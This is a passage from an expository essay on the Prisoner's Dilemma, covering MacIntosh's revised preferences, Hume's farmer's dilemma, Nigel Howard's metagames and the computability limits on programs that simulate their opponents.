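According to MacIntosh, Campbell thinks constrained maximization must be a kind of stable reflex that makes a person cooperate with others who have a similar reflex. Whether this breaks the circle depends on what makes two reflexes similar. If they are similar because they are built the same way, as they would be if everyone with the reflex had the same implant, Row can establish that Column has it without considering what he will do. But if they are similar because they make their owners cooperate with the same people, all fifteen divisions are possible again. Campbell and Danielson both defended solutions of Gauthier's type against the charge of circularity without changing what the players want, and Viminitz's article is about their two solutions. Danielson's solution took the form of working programs.

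The reflex mainly addresses a separate difficulty, the *compliance problem*. Even if the circularity problem is solved, Row gains by defecting once her disposition has led Column to cooperate, just as she would by abandoning a visible intention to imitate him. Gauthier holds that an action is rational if it expresses a disposition that is advantageous to have, but MacIntosh replies that by this stage the advantageous disposition for Row is to defect. If she can drop the old disposition, she should, and Column will foresee this. If she can't, as on Campbell's view, she will cooperate, but MacIntosh thinks the disposition then only causes her to cooperate and gives her no reason to. The circularity problem comes earlier, because it concerns whether the disposition prescribes cooperation at all.

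### Changing what the players want

MacIntosh proposes to solve both problems by having the players revise their preferences before they play. Row's original preferences give her a reason to do this, since others will see the new ones and respond to them. She then cooperates because she wants to, so she doesn't have to constrain herself to comply. It is hard to find preferences that don't recreate the circle. MacIntosh first rejects two orderings that the economist Amartya Sen had suggested a moral person might have.

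The first ordering ranks mutual cooperation highest (3), followed by defecting alone (2), mutual defection (1) and cooperating alone (0). If Row thinks Column is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating has an expected value of 1.5 (the average of 3 and 0), and so does defecting (the average of 2 and 1). She should cooperate only if she thinks Column is more likely to cooperate than defect, and the same is true for Column. So two players who both most want mutual cooperation, and know this about each other, still can't decide what to do if they choose in secret.

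Sen's other ordering ranks both outcomes in which Row cooperates above both in which she defects. This breaks the circle, because Row now cooperates whatever she expects Column to do. But a Column who keeps his original preferences will exploit her, so by her original standards she should not have adopted the ordering.

MacIntosh's own ordering has five parts. From the most to the least preferred, each player should want:

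1. to defect against anyone who she knows has defected or probably will, anyone who always cooperates, and anyone who always defects;
2. mutual cooperation;
3. to cooperate with just those players who choose as if their own first two preferences were 1 and 2, in that order, and whom she does not know to be likely defectors;
4. to defect while a player of that sort cooperates;
5. to cooperate while the other defects.

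Suppose Row and Column both have these preferences and can't see each other's moves. Row has no evidence that Column will defect, and Column is not an unconditional player, so preference 1 does not apply. Cooperating satisfies Row's preference 3, while defecting could satisfy only preference 4. Row therefore has a reason to cooperate that does not depend on predicting Column's move. Column has the same reason, so Row can also expect mutual cooperation.

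The ordering avoids the endless description because preference 3 identifies like-minded players by their first two preferences only. Those two concern moves, unconditional dispositions and an outcome, not like-mindedness, so Row can check whether Column has them without first settling whether she is like-minded.

In *Preference's Progress* (1991), MacIntosh distinguishes this from a weaker proposal, on which Row would come to prefer cooperating *if* Column prefers mutual cooperation. She would then have no preference until she knew his. MacIntosh instead wants her to have a preference from the start *that* she cooperate if Column prefers mutual cooperation and defect if he doesn't. Rachar's reply about the two walkers relied on a similar distinction.

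MacIntosh claims that his solution avoids two further circularities. Row has reason to adopt the new preferences whether or not Column does, so neither player has to wait for the other to change first. By her original standards, she still gets 1 against defectors and 3 against unconditional cooperators, and she can now get 2 against players like herself, who would have defected against her before. When she moves, she bases her choice on Column's preferences, which she can see, so neither has to wait for the other's move.

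### Two weak points in the revised preferences

However, the opening words of preference 1 still allow mutual defection. Suppose Row and Column have all five preferences, but each thinks the other will probably defect. Under preference 1, both then defect, and both turn out to be right. Read literally, the ordering even ranks this result above mutual cooperation, because it puts defecting against a known defector first. So the same two outcomes remain possible, and which one occurs still depends on what the players expect.

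MacIntosh included these words to deal with accidents. Row might learn at the last moment that Column is not fully rational, or that something has prevented him from acting on his preferences, and she would then need a reason to protect herself. Two such players do cooperate if each may treat the other as a likely defector only on such evidence, and not because each suspects that the other suspects them. MacIntosh seems to intend this restriction, and the solution needs it, but he does not include it in the preference as he states it.

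The other weak point is that preference 3 benefits only a narrow group of players. Danielson's conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who cooperates with it, including unconditional cooperators. It therefore lacks the part of preference 1 that favors exploiting them, so it does not count as like-minded. Row could still get mutual cooperation, her second preference, by cooperating with it. But she has reason to do so only if she expects it to cooperate, and it will cooperate only if she does. MacIntosh's ordering removes this circle when both players have that ordering, but the circle remains when one of them meets a conditional cooperator.

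### When the players don't know what cooperating is

Two players can also be fully committed to cooperating and still not know which move to make. MacIntosh takes several such cases from the philosopher Howard Sobel. In one, a player who confesses alone gets 100 and the other gets 1, while each gets 3 if both stay silent and 2 if both confess. Taking turns confessing alone would give each player an average of 50.5, far more than mutual silence, so constrained maximizers would commit to splitting the 100s evenly. But if they play only once, that commitment doesn't determine which of them should confess.

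Sobel concluded that without an authority to run a lottery, even constrained maximizers should defect here. MacIntosh replied that whatever makes it rational to cooperate also makes it rational to agree on a lottery and abide by it. If they can't share a lottery, each could toss their own coin, which would make all four outcomes equally likely and give an average of 26.5. Without coins, they could still both stay silent and get 3. Our Prisoner's Dilemma avoids this difficulty because taking turns as the only defector would average 1.5, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation.

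A lottery can select a move for players who are already committed to cooperating, but it can't determine whether they are committed, so it doesn't solve Campbell's problem. Sometimes, though, players need a lottery. In another of Sobel's cases, both players get nothing unless they make the same move. One gets 3 if both stay silent and 2 if both confess, while the other gets 2 if both stay silent and 3 if both confess. Neither can choose without knowing what the other will choose. MacIntosh considers letting one player go first, since the other would then do best to make the same move. But nothing determines who should go first, so both would race to do so and could easily end up making different moves.

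## Playing in turn: what an order of moves repairs

Sometimes circumstances determine who goes first. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume described two neighboring farmers who need each other's help with the harvest. "Your corn is ripe today; mine will be so tomorrow," one of them reasons, so he would have to help first and trust his neighbor to return the favor. But neither has any kindness for the other, and he doesn't expect gratitude, so he stays at home. His neighbor does the same the next day, and both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a Prisoner's Dilemma played in turn, and Hume described it long before Flood and Dresher discussed the ordinary version. Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf call it the *farmer's dilemma*.

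### The farmer's dilemma

Row is the farmer who decides first, Column is the neighbor, and helping counts as cooperating. Row chooses C or D. Column sees Row's move before he chooses, so his strategy must contain a reply to each of her two possible moves. He can therefore choose any of the four conditional moves.

| Row's move | Column: Cu | Column: Du | Column: I | Column: O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
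| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Each of the eight cells has exactly one outcome, as always when one player's move is unconditional. The pairs that lacked a unique outcome in simultaneous play all had Row responding to Column, which she can't do here.

In some games, playing in turn is all the players need. In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag together, which is worth 4 to each, or either can hunt hare for 3. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. If they choose at the same time, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and each hunter may worry about which equilibrium the other expects. If one hunter goes first, this worry disappears, because the second does best by joining a stag hunt that has already started. The first hunter can therefore hunt stag and get 4.

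The farmers do worse, because Column gains by not returning the favor. By defecting, he gets 3 instead of 2 if Row has helped him, and 1 instead of 0 if she hasn't. Row can therefore expect him to defect whatever she does, which leaves her with 0 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so they both defect. Game theorists call this reasoning, from the last move back to the first, *backward induction*.

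Checking the cells for Nash equilibria gives the same result. If both cooperate, Column could get 3 by switching to Du. If Row cooperates and Column defects, Row could do better by defecting. If Row defects against Cu or O, Column gets 0 and could get 1 from Du. If Row defects against I, she gets 1 and could get 2 by cooperating. Only D against Du remains, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium in *pure strategies*, which involve no randomising.

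The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this equilibrium weak because Column could switch from Du to I without losing anything, since the two rules differ only in their reply to cooperation and Row doesn't cooperate. Suppose Column chooses between them at random, imitating with probability *p* and otherwise always defecting. Row then expects 2*p* from cooperating, since she gets 2 from an imitator and 0 from a defector, and she gets 1 from defecting in either case. She gains nothing by cooperating as long as *p* is no more than ½. There is therefore an equilibrium for each value of *p* from 0 to ½, and both players defect in all of them.

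Reinhard Selten defended a stricter test in a 1975 paper. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* requires the players' strategies to be best replies from every point in the game, including points they never reach. If Row cooperated, Column would get more by defecting than by imitating, so the test rules out any chance of imitation and leaves only Du.

Row can also use the calculation with *p* to decide whether to trust a stranger. Suppose some neighbors return favors out of habit and the rest never do. Row should help if she thinks more than half of them return favors, which is the same threshold a constrained maximizer uses. Hume's farmer doesn't expect a favor to be returned, since he is sure his neighbor has no kindness for him.

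Economists study a similar problem in the *trust game*. Row has some money and can pass part of it to Column. The amount passed triples, and Column may return as much of it as he likes. In a restricted version, Row has one unit and must pass all or nothing, and Column must return two units or nothing. Row ends with 1 if she passes nothing, 2 if she passes the unit and Column returns two, and 0 if she passes it and he returns nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this version is exactly the farmer's dilemma. Strictly, Column would need money of his own to pay Row after receiving nothing, but he would never choose to do so anyway.

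The trust game also shows that cooperating means something different for each player. Row's cooperation is generous or trusting, because she takes a risk. Column's is better described as fair, because he already has the money and risks nothing by cooperating.

### Drawing lots for the first move

Unlike the players in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the farmers are not in identical positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restores the symmetry by having a referee draw lots to decide who goes first. Before the draw, each player chooses an opening move, in case she goes first, and one of the four conditional moves, in case she goes second. Each player therefore has 2 × 4 = 8 strategies, which makes 64 possible pairs.

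Suppose Row chooses to play D if she goes first and the opposite of Column's move if she goes second, while Column chooses to play C if he goes first and D if he goes second. If Row goes first, both defect and each gets 1. If Column goes first, he cooperates and Row defects, so she gets 3 and he gets 0. On average, Row gets 2 and Column gets ½. Every other pair can be worked out in the same way, and none is contradictory or indeterminate, because the player drawn to go first always has a move that doesn't depend on the other's.

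Two players who play C when going first and copy the other's move when going second always cooperate, and each gets 2. But Row can raise her average to 2½ by always defecting when she goes second. Column's average then falls to 1, and he can raise it to 2 by defecting in both roles. This leaves Row with an average of ½. She does better by also defecting when she goes first, and then both players get 1.

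They can't escape this by choosing a different combination of opening and reply. A player's opening matters only when she goes first, and her reply matters only when she goes second, so a pair of strategies is an equilibrium only if it is one for each result of the draw. Each result gives the farmer's dilemma, whose only pure-strategy equilibrium is D against Du. The symmetric game therefore also has only one such equilibrium, in which both players open with D and reply with Du, so the dilemma remains even though the order of moves has removed the incoherence.

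### Testing the other player's rule in a sequential game

Even the incoherence returns if the players respond to each other's rules instead of each other's moves. Suppose that Row is buying a car from Column and has to pay before he hands over the title. She pays only if he is the kind of seller who would hand over the title in return for payment. Column doesn't want to penalise an honest buyer for a bank's mistake, so he ignores whether the money has arrived. He hands over the title if she is the kind of buyer who would pay a seller like him.

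Their rules are:

- Row opens with C if Column would answer C with C, and otherwise opens with D.
- Column, whatever Row has done, answers with C if Row's rule would have her open with C against him, and otherwise answers with D.

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the two rules. Suppose Row's rule has her open with C against Column. His rule then has him answer C with C, as Row required. Now suppose Row's rule has her open with D. Column then answers everything with D, so he would have answered C with D too, and Row was right to open with D.

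If Column reverses his answer, no outcome is consistent with both players' rules. He now cooperates if Row's rule would have her open with D against him, and defects if it would have her open with C. If she opens with C, he would answer C with D, so her rule requires her to open with D. If she opens with D, he would answer C with C, so her rule requires her to open with C.

We can compare these cases with simultaneous play by writing *r* for Row's opening and *c* for Column's answer to a cooperative opening. Row's rule requires *r* = *c*. Column's original rule requires *c* = *r*, so the two rules are those of two imitators. His reversed rule requires *c* to be the opposite of *r*, so the two rules are those of an imitator and an opposite-player.

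Row still moves first, and Column could still see her move if he looked. But her move depends on how he would respond, and his response depends on how she would move. The rules can determine an outcome only if one of these can be settled without the other. Having Row move on Monday and Column on Tuesday doesn't help if each player's rule depends on what the other would do rather than on what the other has done.

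The problem disappears if Column checks whether the money has arrived. He then imitates Row's move, answering C with C and D with D, and Row can know this before she knows her own move. Under her rule she pays, and he hands over the title. When both cooperate, an observer could not tell this Column from one who inspects Row's rule. The two differ in what they would have done, after mutual defection, had Row cooperated instead, since the imitator would have cooperated and the Column who inspects rules would still have defected.

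### Nigel Howard's metagames

An order can also prevent incoherence between rules, but it must specify who conditions on whom. Nigel Howard worked out such an order in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971). He started with an ordinary game and built larger games called *metagames*, in which one player chooses as if he knew the strategy the other had chosen in the smaller game.

[PD] denotes the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses C or D. In the metagame C[PD], where the letter in front stands for Column, Column chooses a reply to each of Row's two moves. He therefore has the strategies Cu, Du, I and O, while Row still has only C and D. This is the farmer's dilemma again, with the same payoff table.

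In RC[PD], Row gets to respond in turn. She chooses a move against each of Column's four strategies, so she has sixteen strategies, and Column still has four. A pair of strategies determines the players' moves in two steps:

1. Row's strategy gives her move against the strategy that Column has chosen.
2. Column's strategy gives his reply to that move.

For example, suppose Row cooperates only with an imitator and Column has chosen O. Row's strategy gives D against O, and O replies to D with C, so Row gets 3 and Column gets 0. Each of the 16 × 4 = 64 pairs has exactly one outcome, since neither step depends on a later one.

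Bastianello and Ismail describe Howard's metagames as games in which only one player at a time can condition on the other's action, while the other player must play a fixed action. This is true of C[PD], but in RC[PD] both players can use conditional strategies, with Column's strategy responding to Row's move and Row's strategy responding to Column's strategy.

This is why a metagame can't include both the buyer and the seller who inspected each other's rules. Row's rule in the metagame was about how Column would answer her move. If Column's answer may also depend on Row's rule, he needs a higher-level strategy, and Row's sixteen strategies include no response to it. Alfred Tarski had dealt with the liar paradox similarly. In his hierarchy of languages, a sentence can attribute truth only to sentences of a lower level, so no sentence can deny its own truth.

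### The cooperative equilibrium

The table gives the payoffs for four of Row's sixteen strategies in RC[PD], described by the opponents with whom she cooperates.

| Row cooperates with | Column: Cu | Column: Du | Column: I | Column: O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **nobody** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **I only** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Cu and I** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **everybody** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

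Howard observed that this game has an equilibrium in which both players cooperate. Column imitates, and Row cooperates only with an imitator, a strategy Danielson calls reciprocal cooperation. Each player gets 2, and neither can gain by switching. With any other strategy, Row would either cooperate with the imitator and still get 2, or defect against him and get 1. If Column switched to Du, both would defect and he would get 1. If he switched to Cu or O, he would cooperate while Row defected, and he would get 0.

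Another reason to expect these strategies is that cooperating only with an imitator is Row's best response to each of Column's four strategies. She gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting against Cu, 1 instead of 0 by defecting against Du, 2 instead of 1 by cooperating with I, and 3 instead of 0 by defecting against O. Each of her other fifteen strategies gives her a lower payoff in at least one of these cases, so she doesn't have to predict what Column will choose. Column can work this out, and if he expects her to cooperate only with an imitator, he does best to imitate.

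In the farmer's dilemma, the same kind of reasoning favored defection. Du was never worse for Column than his other strategies, and Row's best response was to defect. Adding one more level changes the result because Row can now make her cooperation depend on whether Column would return it. Bastianello and Ismail needed the Pareto rule to make two imitators cooperate in simultaneous play, but RC[PD] needs neither that rule nor a payoff for disagreement.

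RC[PD] has two other equilibria in pure strategies. One is mutual defection, in which Row never cooperates and Column plays Du. Neither player can get more than 1 against the other's strategy. In the other equilibrium, Column imitates and Row cooperates with both Cu and I. Both players get 2 here as well. Row would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator when she could exploit it, but this doesn't lower her payoff because Column is imitating.

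According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, CR[PD], in which the players exchange roles, also has an equilibrium with mutual cooperation, and so does every game at a higher level. In CRC[PD], for example, Column can choose any of his four strategies in response to each of Row's sixteen, which gives him 4¹⁶ strategies, or more than four billion. One of these is to imitate regardless of which strategy Row has chosen. If Row cooperates only with imitators, any alternative would still select Cu, Du, I or O against her, and none of these gets him more than 2. Row still can't get more than 2 from an imitator, so the cooperative pair remains an equilibrium.

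### Does a larger game solve the original one?

Anatol Rapoport, the psychologist and game theorist who devised Tit for Tat, became a prominent supporter of Howard's metagame solution. In 1966 he had given a different argument for cooperating. A rational player facing an equally rational opponent can expect both of them to reach the same decision, so she should choose as if choosing for both. J. V. Howard notes that Rapoport did not press this argument strongly. Rapoport's *Escape From Paradox* (1967) used game theory to illustrate how broadening the logical framework of a paradox can sometimes solve it.

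The broader framework changes the conclusion of the dominance argument without changing what Row wants, which is an advantage over MacIntosh's revised preferences. In the original table, Row is always better off defecting. In RC[PD], cooperating only with an imitator is never worse for her than cooperating with nobody, and it is better when she meets an imitator.

But a solution to the larger game is useful to the players only if they can play it. Row can choose a strategy without knowing Column's, just as a complete strategy for chess contains replies to moves that the opponent may never make. But she needs the relevant information before she has to act. A chess player sees the opponent's move before replying to it, whereas a prisoner in a separate cell never finds out her accomplice's strategy, so she never learns which of her four planned responses to use. The original argument for defection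 therefore still applies to her.

Players who are transparent, in Gauthier's sense, would have the information, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises three further questions about them. How do they decide which level of game to play? Who imitates, and who uses reciprocal cooperation? Why should either player expect the other to carry out a strategy when the other would gain by ignoring it?

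### Choosing a level and a role

Both players prefer RC[PD] to the farmer's dilemma, because backward reasoning gives each of them 2 in RC[PD] and 1 in the farmer's dilemma. Each does equally well in RC[PD] and CR[PD], but they have to choose the same game, and their indifference doesn't help them do this. The next table shows what happens if each player picks one of the two cooperative roles without consulting the other.

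| | Column imitates | Column cooperates only with an imitator |
|---|---|---|
| **Row imitates** | both cooperate or both defect | both cooperate |
| **Row cooperates only with an imitator** | both cooperate | neither strategy has an entry for the other |

If they pick different roles, they cooperate. If both imitate, two outcomes fit their rules, as in simultaneous play. If both choose to cooperate only with an imitator, they are two reciprocal cooperators, and neither has a response to the other. Howard's order prevents incoherence once the roles are fixed, but incoherence can still arise while the players are trying to settle their roles.

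A referee could assign the roles by lot, as in the symmetric version of the farmer's dilemma. Each player would submit one of the four conditional moves, to use if the other player responds to her strategy, and one of the sixteen higher-level strategies, to use if she responds to his. This gives each player 4 × 16 = 64 strategies. If both submit imitation for the lower role and reciprocal cooperation for the higher one, they cooperate whatever the result of the draw, and neither could do better by submitting something else. The game is then symmetric and has a cooperative equilibrium, but it requires a referee. The players could instead rely on a convention, for example that the older player always imitates.

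### Carrying out the strategy

The remaining, harder question is why anyone should carry out the strategy. Suppose the farmers play RC[PD] over several days. Column first announces how he will respond to Row. Row hears the announcement and decides whether to help. Column then helps or stays at home.

If Column's announcement is binding, Row should help only if he has announced that he will imitate her. Column can therefore expect 0 from announcing Cu, 1 from Du, 2 from I and 0 from O. So he announces I, Row helps him, and he helps her in return. Backward induction led to mutual defection in the farmer's dilemma, but here it leads to mutual help because Column commits himself before Row moves.

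If the announcement is not binding, the players are back in Hume's situation. Once Row has helped, Column gets 3 by staying at home and 2 by keeping his word. Row can foresee this, so she ignores the announcement and stays at home too. In this version only Column has to be bound. Row chooses after hearing his rule, and if she believes that he will imitate her, she gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

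When the players make their final moves at the same time, each has a reason to break their word. This is why Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that metagames don't remove the dilemma. A player who convinces the other to cooperate, by metagames or any other means, can do better by defecting. This creates a further game, which Robinson says has the same structure as the original.

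Suppose that Row and Column have inspected each other's strategies and found that these prescribe mutual cooperation. Each now decides in secret whether to carry out their strategy or abandon it and defect. If both carry it out, each gets 2. If only one abandons it, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both abandon it, each gets 1. These are the payoffs of the original table, with "carry out" in place of "cooperate", so each player does better by abandoning the strategy, whatever the other does. Adding another level of strategies doesn't help, because each player still has to choose whether to carry out the last one.

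Robinson's objection is another form of Gauthier's compliance problem and has the same limits. It works when a player's strategy is only an intention that the other player can see, but fails if she can't abandon the strategy or if she knows that the other will see her final move before replying. Howard's calculations are correct if something holds the players to their strategies, but nothing in the metagames themselves does.

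Nigel Howard (1976) calls his solution "descriptive, not normative" in *Prisoner's Dilemma: The Solution by General Metagames*, published the year after Robinson's paper. He did not claim that it tells a player what to do. It shows that cooperation is an equilibrium in a suitably enlarged game. On this reading, two people who cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma need not be irrational or confused about their payoffs. Each may be responding to how the other would react, and their expectations may support each other.

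This is a reasonable defence against the complaint that the theory doesn't tell a player which level to choose, since a description only has to fit the level at which people actually reason. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium of RC[PD], so a descriptive theory has to explain why some pairs of players reach one equilibrium and some the other. It also has to explain why people who could gain by breaking their word keep it often enough for others to rely on them. Gratitude, reputation or fear of a court might be the reason, but then these motives account for some of the cooperation that the theory attributes to conditional strategies.

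A designer who builds the players in advance can answer Robinson more directly, because a player with a fixed procedure can't abandon it at the last moment. But the designer has to give up the separate levels of Howard's hierarchy. In RC[PD] the two players have different kinds of strategy, and each meets only opponents of the kind its own strategy covers. A designed player may have to face any opponent, including an exact copy of itself, and a player and its copy can't occupy different levels. Danielson therefore made his players computer programs that could read and execute one another. Any two of these programs can meet, but a pair may compute forever without making a move.

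## Programs that run each other and never finish

Nigel Howard needed separate levels because no list of strategies can contain every possible response to the strategies on it. With *n* kinds of player, there are 2ⁿ ways to cooperate with some and defect against the rest, and 2ⁿ is always more than *n*. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, therefore restricts players to algorithms that read their opponent's text, as in J. V. Howard's tournament, so nobody has to assign levels. But most patterns of response have no program that carries them out, and some programs never produce a move.

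### Two imitators

The rule "imitate" requires Row to make the same move as Column, but it doesn't specify how she can find out his move. If the players are programs, the obvious method is to run the opponent's program. J. V. Howard remarks that this seems at first to make his tournament easy, because a program can simulate its opponent's move and then choose its own best move. Let A be Row's program and B be Column's. Suppose both imitate in this way, and the organiser gives each program its own text and its opponent's.

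1. A needs B's move against A, so it runs B with the text of A as input.
2. The simulated B needs A's move against B, so it runs A with the text of B as input.
3. The simulated A is now where the original A was in step 1, so it runs B with the text of A as input.

Each simulation must finish before the one that started it can continue, and none ever finishes. Column's computer does the same, starting from B. A real computer would eventually run out of memory before either player had moved.

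This pair has two consistent outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but the programs run forever without reaching either. If B does the opposite instead of imitating, no outcome is consistent, and the programs again run forever. An observer who saw only that the programs never finish couldn't tell which kind of pair they were.

Programs can fail to move even when their rules determine a single outcome. Suppose A and B each run the opponent first and then cooperate whatever the result. Both follow the rule Cu, so the only consistent outcome is mutual cooperation, but neither program ever moves because each simulation starts another. Deleting the simulation would fix the programs without changing their rule. Non-termination therefore comes from the procedure a program uses, unlike contradiction and indeterminacy, which come from the rules.

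Danielson calls a pair of programs "incoherent" if they enter endless loops and can't move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two programs that each try to determine the other's move and do the opposite. It adds that the result depends on how the programs are implemented, although an endless loop is likely. On this view, a successful program must be able to move when paired with many different partners, including copies of itself, and must get good outcomes when it does.

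The requirement about copies matters because a program that does well enough to become common will often meet itself. Suppose five simulating imitators and five unconditional defectors each play everyone else once, and both players score 0 if neither moves. Each imitator scores 1 against each of the five defectors and 0 against each of the other four imitators, for a total of 5. Each defector scores 1 in each of its nine matches, for a total of 9. If the imitators had cooperated with one another, each would have scored 13.

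Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, thinks the undecided cases among Danielson's players are real features of the problem, and he warns against using an elegant program to avoid them. He sees no difficulty when two constrained maximizers meet, because either can safely cooperate first and the other will follow. But two reciprocal cooperators are stuck, since each would exploit an opponent who cooperated unconditionally. His solution for the constrained maximizers works only if one of them moves before learning the other's move. The simulating imitators never do this, so they are stuck too.

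### No forecaster works against every opponent

A program might instead analyze its opponent's code without running it. For example, it could detect that A has called B twice on the same input and infer that the simulation will never end. Such methods work in some cases, but no program can predict what every opponent will do.

Suppose somebody offers a forecaster, F. Given the texts of any two programs P and Q, F always finishes, and it correctly reports whether P plays C, plays D or never moves when its opponent is Q. We can use F to build another program, K, which works as follows:

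1. K receives the text of its opponent, Q.
2. K runs F to find out what Q would do against a copy of Q.
3. K plays D if the forecast is C, and plays C if the forecast is D or "never moves".

Now let K play a copy of itself. K receives its own text, so F has to forecast what K does against K. If F forecasts C, K plays D. If F forecasts D, or forecasts that K never moves, K plays C. The forecast is wrong in every case, so F can't exist.

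Logicians call this a *diagonal argument*. The name comes from a table that lists every program down the side and again along the top. Each cell contains the move that the program on the left makes against the program above, so the diagonal contains each program's move against itself. K reverses every entry on the diagonal, including its own, so the table's entry for K against itself can't be correct. F's designer could add a special case for K, but a new K, built from the revised forecaster, would defeat it.

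F has to forecast correctly and always finish, and a program can do either without the other. A program that runs P on Q is right whenever P moves, but it doesn't always finish. If we build K from this program, K runs K against K, and the simulation never ends. A program that always forecasts D always finishes, but it is often wrong.

The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever finish. If a program H could always do this, F could use H to check whether P finishes against Q, run P if it does, and otherwise report that P never moves. Since F can't exist, H can't either. An imitator therefore has no general way to check, before starting a simulation, whether it will end.

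Better computers would not help. Rubinstein relies on *Church's thesis*, which holds that a very simple device called a *Turing machine* can carry out any procedure we would recognise as a calculation. A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. The thesis is not a theorem, but every alternative definition of computation that Rubinstein mentions has turned out to be equivalent to this one. If the thesis is right, an argument that no Turing machine can forecast every opponent applies to every program.

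Rubinstein also describes a machine that no opponent predicts correctly. It runs its opponent on its own text, and if the opponent finishes with a move, it makes a different one. In a game with two moves, this machine is a simulating opposite-player. If an imitator finishes against it, the machine makes the other move, so the imitator has failed to match it. Better programming of the imitator therefore can't remove the contradiction between I and O.

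### Rational players as machines

These results limit rational play as well as imitation if a rational player is supposed to work out what the opponent will do and make the best reply. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) expressed dissatisfaction with the foundations of game theory and wrote that he could name at least ten rival notions of equilibrium for games in which moves convey information, each with a serious case behind it. He wanted game theorists to model how players reach their decisions, and the second part of the essay (Binmore, 1988) explored treating rational players as computing machines. If they are machines, the diagonal argument applies to them. In *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, Anderlini (1990) proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even if it faces only opponents that optimise. Anderlini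 interprets this to mean that it is not always possible to decide whether a player is rational.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who only wants the best reply doesn't need to predict the opponent's move, because defection is dominant. A program that always defects is therefore rational in Binmore's sense. The diagonal argument matters in this game only to players who want their cooperation to depend on the opponent's.

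In other games the best reply depends on the opponent's move, and whether a machine can always find it may depend on what happens when a program never finishes. Rubinstein assumes that each player then makes a fixed *default* move. He shows that if the two defaults are best replies to each other, each player has a machine that always makes a best reply. In the stag hunt, for example, both defaults could be to hunt hare. Row's program runs Column's and makes the same choice. If Column's program finishes, Row matches his choice, which is her best reply. If it never finishes, neither does hers, so both hunt hare, and hers is still a best reply. Two such programs run each other forever, so the players get 3 each, when they could have got 4 each by hunting stag.

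If Row's default is changed to stag and Column's stays at hare, the same two programs leave Row hunting stag alone, and she gets 0. No other program can guarantee her a best reply either, because Column can use a program that runs hers and does the opposite. Whichever animal she hunts, she would have done better with the other. Rubinstein calls the choice of default arbitrary and notes that an ordinary description of a game doesn't include one. Somebody must also know that a program will never finish before applying the default, and because of the halting problem, a referee who is also a machine can't always know this.

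Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that two agents who know each other's algorithms can both act rationally if they play only games from a natural subset of "solvable" games and face only opponents whose algorithms are rational. They then reach a Nash equilibrium. K isn't a problem under these conditions because nobody would enter it, but a tournament open to all programs can't rule it out.

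The difficulty returns in repeated games, even for players who care only about their own payoffs, because always defecting may not be the best strategy against an opponent who reacts to earlier moves. Nachbar and Zame found in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that a machine can play some strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to which no machine can play a best response. Knowing the opponent's program doesn't help a player facing such a strategy, because there is no program that plays a best response to it.

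Rubinstein doubts that we can learn much about the limits of human reasoning from the lack of a perfectly rational machine. He thinks simpler limits on time, size and the ability to calculate cause the interesting difficulties. A tournament has to impose such limits anyway in order to end.

### Cutting off the simulation

Suppose the rules allow a fixed number of nested simulations. A program with *n* levels left runs its opponent with *n* − 1 levels left, and a program with no levels left plays C without running anything. Every match now ends. The table shows the moves, and its last column lists the imitator's move first.

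| Levels allowed | Two imitators | Two opposite-players | Imitator and opposite-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | CC | CC | CC |
| 1 | CC | DD | CD |
| 2 | CC | CC | DD |
| 3 | CC | DD | DC |
| 4 | CC | CC | CC |

Two imitators always cooperate, because the program at the bottom plays C and every program above it copies that move. Like the Pareto rule, the limit determines which of two consistent outcomes occurs. If the program at the bottom played D, two imitators would always defect.

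Limiting the number of levels guarantees that the programs move, but not that they follow their rules. Two opposite-players reverse the move at every level, so both play C if the number of levels is even and D if it is odd. Because they make the same move, both break their rules, although both would follow them if they made different moves. As the limit rises, an imitator and an opposite-player pass through all four cells of the payoff table, in the same order as the players who kept adjusting their moves, and at every limit one of them breaks its rule.

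It also lets designers manipulate the number of levels. Suppose two designers enter opposite-players and each chooses the number of levels for their own program. An even number makes the program play C, and an odd number makes it play D. If one designer chooses an even number and the other an odd number, both programs obey their rules, but the one with the odd number gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each designer does better with an odd number whatever the other chooses, so they face the original Prisoner's Dilemma again and both programs defect.

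Imitators have a similar weakness if the designers share a limit but choose their own bottom moves. With an even limit, the chain of simulations that starts from Row's program also ends with Row's program, so she plays the bottom move she chose and gains one unit by choosing D. With an odd limit, the chain ends with Column's program, so each player makes the move the other designer chose. If Row chooses D, Column defects against her and she loses two units, so she should choose C. Whether two self-interested designers end up with cooperating imitators therefore depends on whether the limit is odd or even, which has nothing to do with the meaning of "I will if you will".

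Philipps proposes a different default, which is that two players with the same rule should cooperate if the rule doesn't determine what they should do. Two imitators would then cooperate, and so would two reciprocal cooperators. To apply this default, a program has to compare the two rules before it starts simulating, because it can't learn by waiting that a simulation will never end.

### Fast and slow programs

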